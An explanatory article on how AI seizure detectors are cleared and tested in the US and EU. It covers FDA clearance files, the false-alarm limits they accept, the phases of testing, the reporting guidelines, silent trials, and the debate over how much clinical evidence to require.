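A company can sell a seizure detector in the United States without showing that it speeds up treatment or helps patients recover. The usual route is a 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows the FDA that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two products must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions of safety or effectiveness. The main clinical evidence for seizure detectors has been their agreement with experts on stored recordings.

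### What the FDA accepted

In April 2025 the FDA cleared Ceribell's Seizure Detection Software (file K241589) for patients aged one year or older. Ceribell had run it on stored headband recordings from 1,701 patients, about half of them under 18. Three neurologists reviewed the recordings without seeing the software's output, and at least two had to agree on a seizure. The software had to meet two criteria at each of its three notification levels:

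- The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for positive percent agreement had to be at least 70%. This is the share of the experts' seizure episodes that the software found, so the formula is the same as for sensitivity.
- The upper end of the interval for false positives had to be at most 0.446 an hour.

| Seizure burden | Episodes | Found by the software (95% interval) | False positives per 24 hours |
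|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 346 | 93.9% (90.0–96.5) | 4.2 |
| At least 50% | 143 | 96.5% (92.1–98.8) | 2.0 |
| At least 90% | 68 | 94.1% (85.5–98.5) | 0.9 |

The software passed easily, but the limit of 0.446 false positives an hour is high. It allows 10.7 a day per patient, or 128 a day on a 12-bed unit that records everyone around the clock. At five minutes each, those alarms would take almost 11 hours of staff time a day. Even the measured rate at the 10% level would mean about 51 a day on that unit. Children aged 1 to 11 had 6.5 false positives a day, twice the adult rate of 3.2. The file gives neither the total recording time nor the number of false positives, so a hospital can't calculate precision from it.

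Both limits date to at least 2019. Innolitics' copy of the file on Ceribell's first seizure detector lists them as non-inferiority criteria in a test on 60 adults that also included Persyst 13. They probably reflect what an older product could do, since nothing in the summary suggests that anyone derived them from the number of alarms ward staff can answer. Epitel used the same limits for REMI-AI in 2024, with Ceribell's detector as the comparison product.

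The limits don't always apply to each group of patients separately. When the FDA cleared a version for babies under one year in November 2025, the software had to pass only on the combined data from 713 patients. Of the 18 confidence limits for separate age groups, five fell outside the criteria. Among the most premature babies, for example, the software found six of eight episodes with a burden of at least 90%, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 60%. Small numbers explain much of this, but they also mean the test can't show whether the software is good enough for those babies.

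Both clearances include a change control plan, which lets Ceribell release improved versions without a new application if they meet the same criteria on independent recordings. An update could produce more than twice as many false positives as the version in the table and still meet those criteria. Ceribell must tell customers about each update, and a hospital that tested an earlier version would have reason to test again.

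### How the intended use shapes the test

The wording of the intended use determines which patients and which answers a company has to test:

| Product | Intended use | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ceribell Seizure Detection Software, 2025 | mark stored EEG for a qualified reader and notify staff of seizure burden | 1,701 patients, 346 seizure episodes |
| REMI-AI Rapid Detection Module, 2024 | notify clinicians outside intensive care; not for status epilepticus | 44 patient records, 22 with seizures |
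| Ceribell Status Epilepticus Monitor, 2023 | diagnose status epilepticus in adults, as one input to treatment | 350 patients, 10 with status epilepticus |

Epitel excluded intensive care and status epilepticus from REMI-AI's stated use, so it did not have to test the detector on the sickest patients. Innolitics gives a lower confidence limit of 78.9% for the detector's sensitivity and an upper limit of 0.164 false alarms an hour, about four a day. Those figures do not show how the detector would perform on a ward outside the stated use.

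The Status Epilepticus Monitor has the most direct influence on treatment, yet its test contained the fewest positive cases. According to the FDA (2023) file, K223504, Ceribell collected a year of recordings from each of six hospitals, so the number is low because the condition is rare. The software found all ten cases. Ceribell first calculated a confidence interval by bootstrap, which resamples the observed patients many times. The interval ran from 100% to 100%, because every resample contained only detected cases. Two other methods gave lower limits of 72% and 78%. The exact method, which Ceribell later used in the infant file wherever the software had found every case, gives a lower limit of 0.025^(1/10) = 69%, so the monitor would have narrowly failed the 70% criterion for the seizure software.

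Ceribell argued that patients with status epilepticus would get drugs "12-24 hours faster", because a neurologist's reading can take that long. It rated this benefit as highly probable because the software had found every case, but a test on stored EEG can't confirm the time saving. Ceribell also argued that a patient whose status epilepticus the software misses is no worse off than under current practice, where the doctor decides without an EEG. That holds only if the doctor ignores the negative result, and a doctor who would have treated on suspicion may hold back after reading "not detected".

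None of these files reports a measured alarm delay or compares reading time, treatment or recovery with and without the software. Neither do the clinical tests in Innolitics' *Ceribell Neurology Review Software*, a copy of a file from June 2026. Innolitics lists more efficient EEG review among the product's benefits, but the tests measured signal quality and agreement with experts on 1,362 patients' recordings.

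Seizure detectors, like most medical AI, are rarely tested for their effect on patient outcomes. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* adds that the researchers could link only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as death or readmission. The researchers searched one trial registry and one database of publications, so they may have missed some studies, but they are unlikely to have missed enough to change the conclusion.

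### Five phases of testing

Sándor Beniczky and Philippe Ryvlin proposed a stricter sequence in 2018, in *Standards for testing and clinical validation of seizure detection devices*. They sorted studies into five phases according to the patients, the recordings, the way the alarms were produced and the reference standard:

| Phase | Typical study |
|---|---|
| 0 | early development of a new method |
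| 1 | proof of principle in a few patients |
| 2 | a dedicated device on patients, with analysis of the recordings afterwards allowed |
| 3 | a fixed algorithm running live at several centres, checked against video-EEG |
| 4 | use in everyday life, usually at home |

Phase 3 requires at least 20 patients with seizures and at least 30 seizures, according to Jeppesen and colleagues' study of the heart-signal patch. This minimum is low, because a detector that finds 27 of 30 seizures has a sensitivity of 90% with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 98%.

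A detector can also reach phase 3 without working for most patients. Jeppesen and colleagues recorded seizures in 36 patients. The device's sensitivity was 90.5% in the 17 whose heart rate rose sharply, but it found only about 12 of the 73 seizures in the other 19. Across all 36, its sensitivity was 43%. Restricting the device to suitable patients is reasonable, provided doctors can identify them first.

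Ceribell's test on 1,701 patients was far larger than phase 3 requires, but the software analysed stored recordings. A large set of recordings gives a precise estimate of sensitivity, but a small live study can reveal lost connections, late alarms and staff who don't respond. Jeppesen and colleagues could report a median delay of 28 seconds (range 15 to 278) because their device was running during the seizures.

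The International League Against Epilepsy and the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology used this scheme to grade the evidence for their 2021 guideline on wearable detectors. The guideline recommends validated wearables only for safety, to detect tonic-clonic seizures, the convulsions most likely to injure or kill. The two organizations found too little reliable evidence for other seizure types. The guideline does not cover hospital EEG software, but the scheme's phases up to phase 3 suit such software well.

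### What studies should report

Three international guidelines list what authors should disclose about a medical AI study. Applied to a seizure detector, they ask for details such as these:

| Guideline | Kind of study | What authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | accuracy against a reference standard | the source of the training and test recordings, the software version, how experts made the labels, and differences between patient groups |
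| DECIDE-AI (2022) | first small-scale use in live care | who used the detector and with what training, how often they followed or overrode it, changes to the software during the study, and errors or harm |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | randomised trials | the software version, how the EEG reached it, what happened when the signal was unreadable, what staff saw, and how they used it in decisions |

DECIDE-AI covers the stage between the other two. A study that follows it would show, for instance, whether nurses silenced the alarm on the second night, which neither an accuracy figure nor a trial's average result would reveal.

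These are checklists for reports. They don't set a minimum sensitivity or specify which study a company must run, so a paper can satisfy every item and still describe a poor detector. Authors don't always follow them. Olsen's *Few randomized clinical trials have been conducted for healthcare machine learning tools* describes a review of 41 randomised trials, none of which fully adhered to CONSORT-AI. Some of those researchers had probably designed their trials before the guideline existed.

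### The European rules

In the European Union, a seizure detector is a medical device under Regulation 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any such software in class IIa or above. Software that marks stored EEG for a neurologist would therefore probably face lighter scrutiny than software that tells an emergency doctor whether a patient is in status epilepticus.

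The manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation. Under European guidance, it should show that the output corresponds to the medical condition, that the software processes its input correctly, and that the results are useful in the intended patients. It must also keep collecting clinical data after the product goes on sale. The regulation's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis, so good accuracy can count as a benefit without proof that patients recover better. The evaluation may therefore be less demanding than it sounds when compared with the American test of equivalence. New clinical investigations are generally compulsory only for implants and class III devices, with exceptions.

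The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. Manufacturers will have to use suitable and representative data, keep logs, and design the product so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, July 2026).

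### What a developer can measure before deployment

Neither system stops a developer from testing more than it requires. Four methods can supply most of the missing measurements before anyone acts on the output:

| Measure | Replay of full recordings | Simulated alarms | Reader study | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed seizures and false alarms | yes | no | no | yes, at that hospital |
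| Delay until the alarm | yes | no | no | yes, including equipment delays |
| Reading time and errors | no | no | yes | no |
| Staff response to alarms | no | in the short term | no | no |
| Treatment given | no | intended treatment only | intended treatment only | no |

In a replay, the developer feeds whole recordings, including artefacts, through the software in order and lets it use only the EEG that would have been available at each moment. A single run gives false alarms per patient, timely sensitivity and net benefit. It costs little because the recordings already exist.

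A replay's results must also be named correctly. Cleveland Clinic's *Harnessing AI to Bring Real-Time EEG Interpretation to the ICU* (2026) describes a pilot on past recordings with about 90% sensitivity and 90% "specificity", but it explains the second figure as nine of ten flagged events being real seizures, which is precision. The article also projects that review time will fall from two or three hours to 10 or 15 minutes. Before relying on that projection, the hospital could test it in a reader study, using the crossover design that separates correct marks from wrong ones.

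To simulate alarms, researchers could reproduce the alarm times from a replay on a training ward. Nurses would answer the alarms alongside their other tasks, with one false alarm per patient-day in some sessions and ten in others. The researchers would learn how long each check takes and whether staff know what to do next. Short sessions couldn't reproduce the fatigue that builds over months, and nurses who know they are in an experiment may respond better than usual.

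A computer model of the care pathway can extend the test to more shifts and staffing levels. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) reviews evaluations that use such models. The result depends on the response times and rates entered into the model, so a developer would need to measure those first.

### Running the detector silently

A silent trial comes closest to real use. The detector analyses the EEG of current patients, but its output goes only to a research team, and staff care for patients as usual.

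The best-documented example is a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery for a blockage. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report that its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original collection. When they ran it on new patients at the same Toronto hospital from August to December 2020, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, it marked all 523 kidneys as blocked.

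The model did poorly on the new images mainly because of their file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the AUC rose to 0.85 when the team saved the new images as JPEGs. The team had first suspected the patients, who were younger than the earlier ones and more often had the blockage on the right, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. A seizure detector could fail in a similar way if a hospital's amplifier filters the signal differently or lists the electrodes in another order.

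Kwong and colleagues had used these patients to repair the model, so they needed others to test it. In a second silent trial with 711 kidneys, the AUC was 0.91. But the area under the precision–sensitivity curve fell from 0.67 to 0.52, probably because only 11% of these kidneys were blocked, compared with 26% in the first trial.

For a seizure detector, the most informative result would be how far its hidden alarms ran ahead of the staff:

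possible time gained = time staff recognised the seizure − time the hidden alarm would have sounded

This is an upper limit, because staff might not have answered at once. But if it is usually close to zero, the hospital has little to gain from the alarm. *AI as an intervention* similarly recommends that silent trials measure an early outcome linked to the one that matters to patients.

A hospital can measure a detector's false-alarm rate in a month but may need much longer to measure its sensitivity. Monitoring all 12 beds on a unit for a month would give 360 patient-days of data. At one false alarm per patient-day, the team would see about 360 false alarms, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.9 and 1.1 per patient-day. At 0.1 seizures per patient-day, it would see only 36 seizures. If the detector found 29 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 65% to 90%, and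 the range would be wider if a few patients had most of the seizures.

An expert also has to look for seizures that the detector missed. Reading all 360 of the 24-hour recordings would take 360 hours, at an hour each. Checking only the hidden alarms, at 11 seconds each, would take little more than an hour but would leave sensitivity unknown. Reading a random sample of the recordings in full is a sensible compromise.

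The team needs a rule for what to do when a hidden alarm reveals an untreated seizure. If researchers see the output live, they can hardly ignore a patient in status epilepticus, but each time they warn the ward, they change the care they are trying to observe. They could avoid this by looking at the output only after the usual expert review, as long as that review happens on schedule.

A silent trial also can't measure anything that depends on people seeing the output, such as whether nurses respond to alarms or tire of false ones, whether a doctor trusts a wrong "no", or whether patients get unnecessary drugs. In the ANSeR trial, the possible increase in drugs for babies without seizures appeared only because staff could see and hear the detector.

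Hospitals that want to run a silent trial have little guidance. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025, and most reported measures such as AUC and precision. Far fewer checked the output against local clinicians' findings about the patients, and relatively few discussed how people would work with the software. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a researcher on the review calls the lack of formal guidelines "concerning". *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a later review, found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire AI models after introducing them.

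### How much to require at the start

One argument for light requirements is that some hospitals have nobody to read an EEG at night. If a neurologist's reading takes 12 hours or more, an imperfect detector may be better than waiting, and patients go without it while trials are run. Clearance based on stored recordings is comparatively quick. Ceribell's seizure software took 310 days from application to decision, according to FDA records, and the company's review software took 90 days, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry.

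Outcome trials are also expensive and may not give a clear answer. A trial like CERTA would need around 60,000 patients to detect a plausible fall in deaths, and no maker of EEG software could afford one that large. By the time it ended, the company might have replaced the version being tested. If regulators required such trials for every detector, small companies would probably leave the market and hospitals would have fewer detectors to choose from.

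Opponents can answer that there are options between testing on stored recordings and running a trial of 60,000 patients. ANSeR needed only 264 newborns to show that staff recognised more seizure hours with a detector, and a silent trial requires no change in care. Waiting until after clearance can also make studies harder to run. Once hospitals have bought a detector, its maker has less reason to pay for a study that might show it doesn't help, and doctors may be reluctant to withhold it from a comparison group.

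The two sides disagree most about human review. The FDA's condition that a qualified user verify all output is a good reason to accept modest evidence, since a reader can reject a false detection. But the argument that detectors improve access concerns hospitals where no such reader is available, so a company that uses it to justify its product can't also rely on an expert to catch the errors.

Light requirements are easiest to defend for software that marks stored EEG, where replaying recordings and running a reader study cover most of the risk. A live alarm needs more evidence, including a measurement of its delay and a silent trial on the ward that will use it. If doctors will give or withhold drugs based on its output before anyone reads the EEG, the maker should first show how live use affects treatment, including for patients who turn out not to have seizures.
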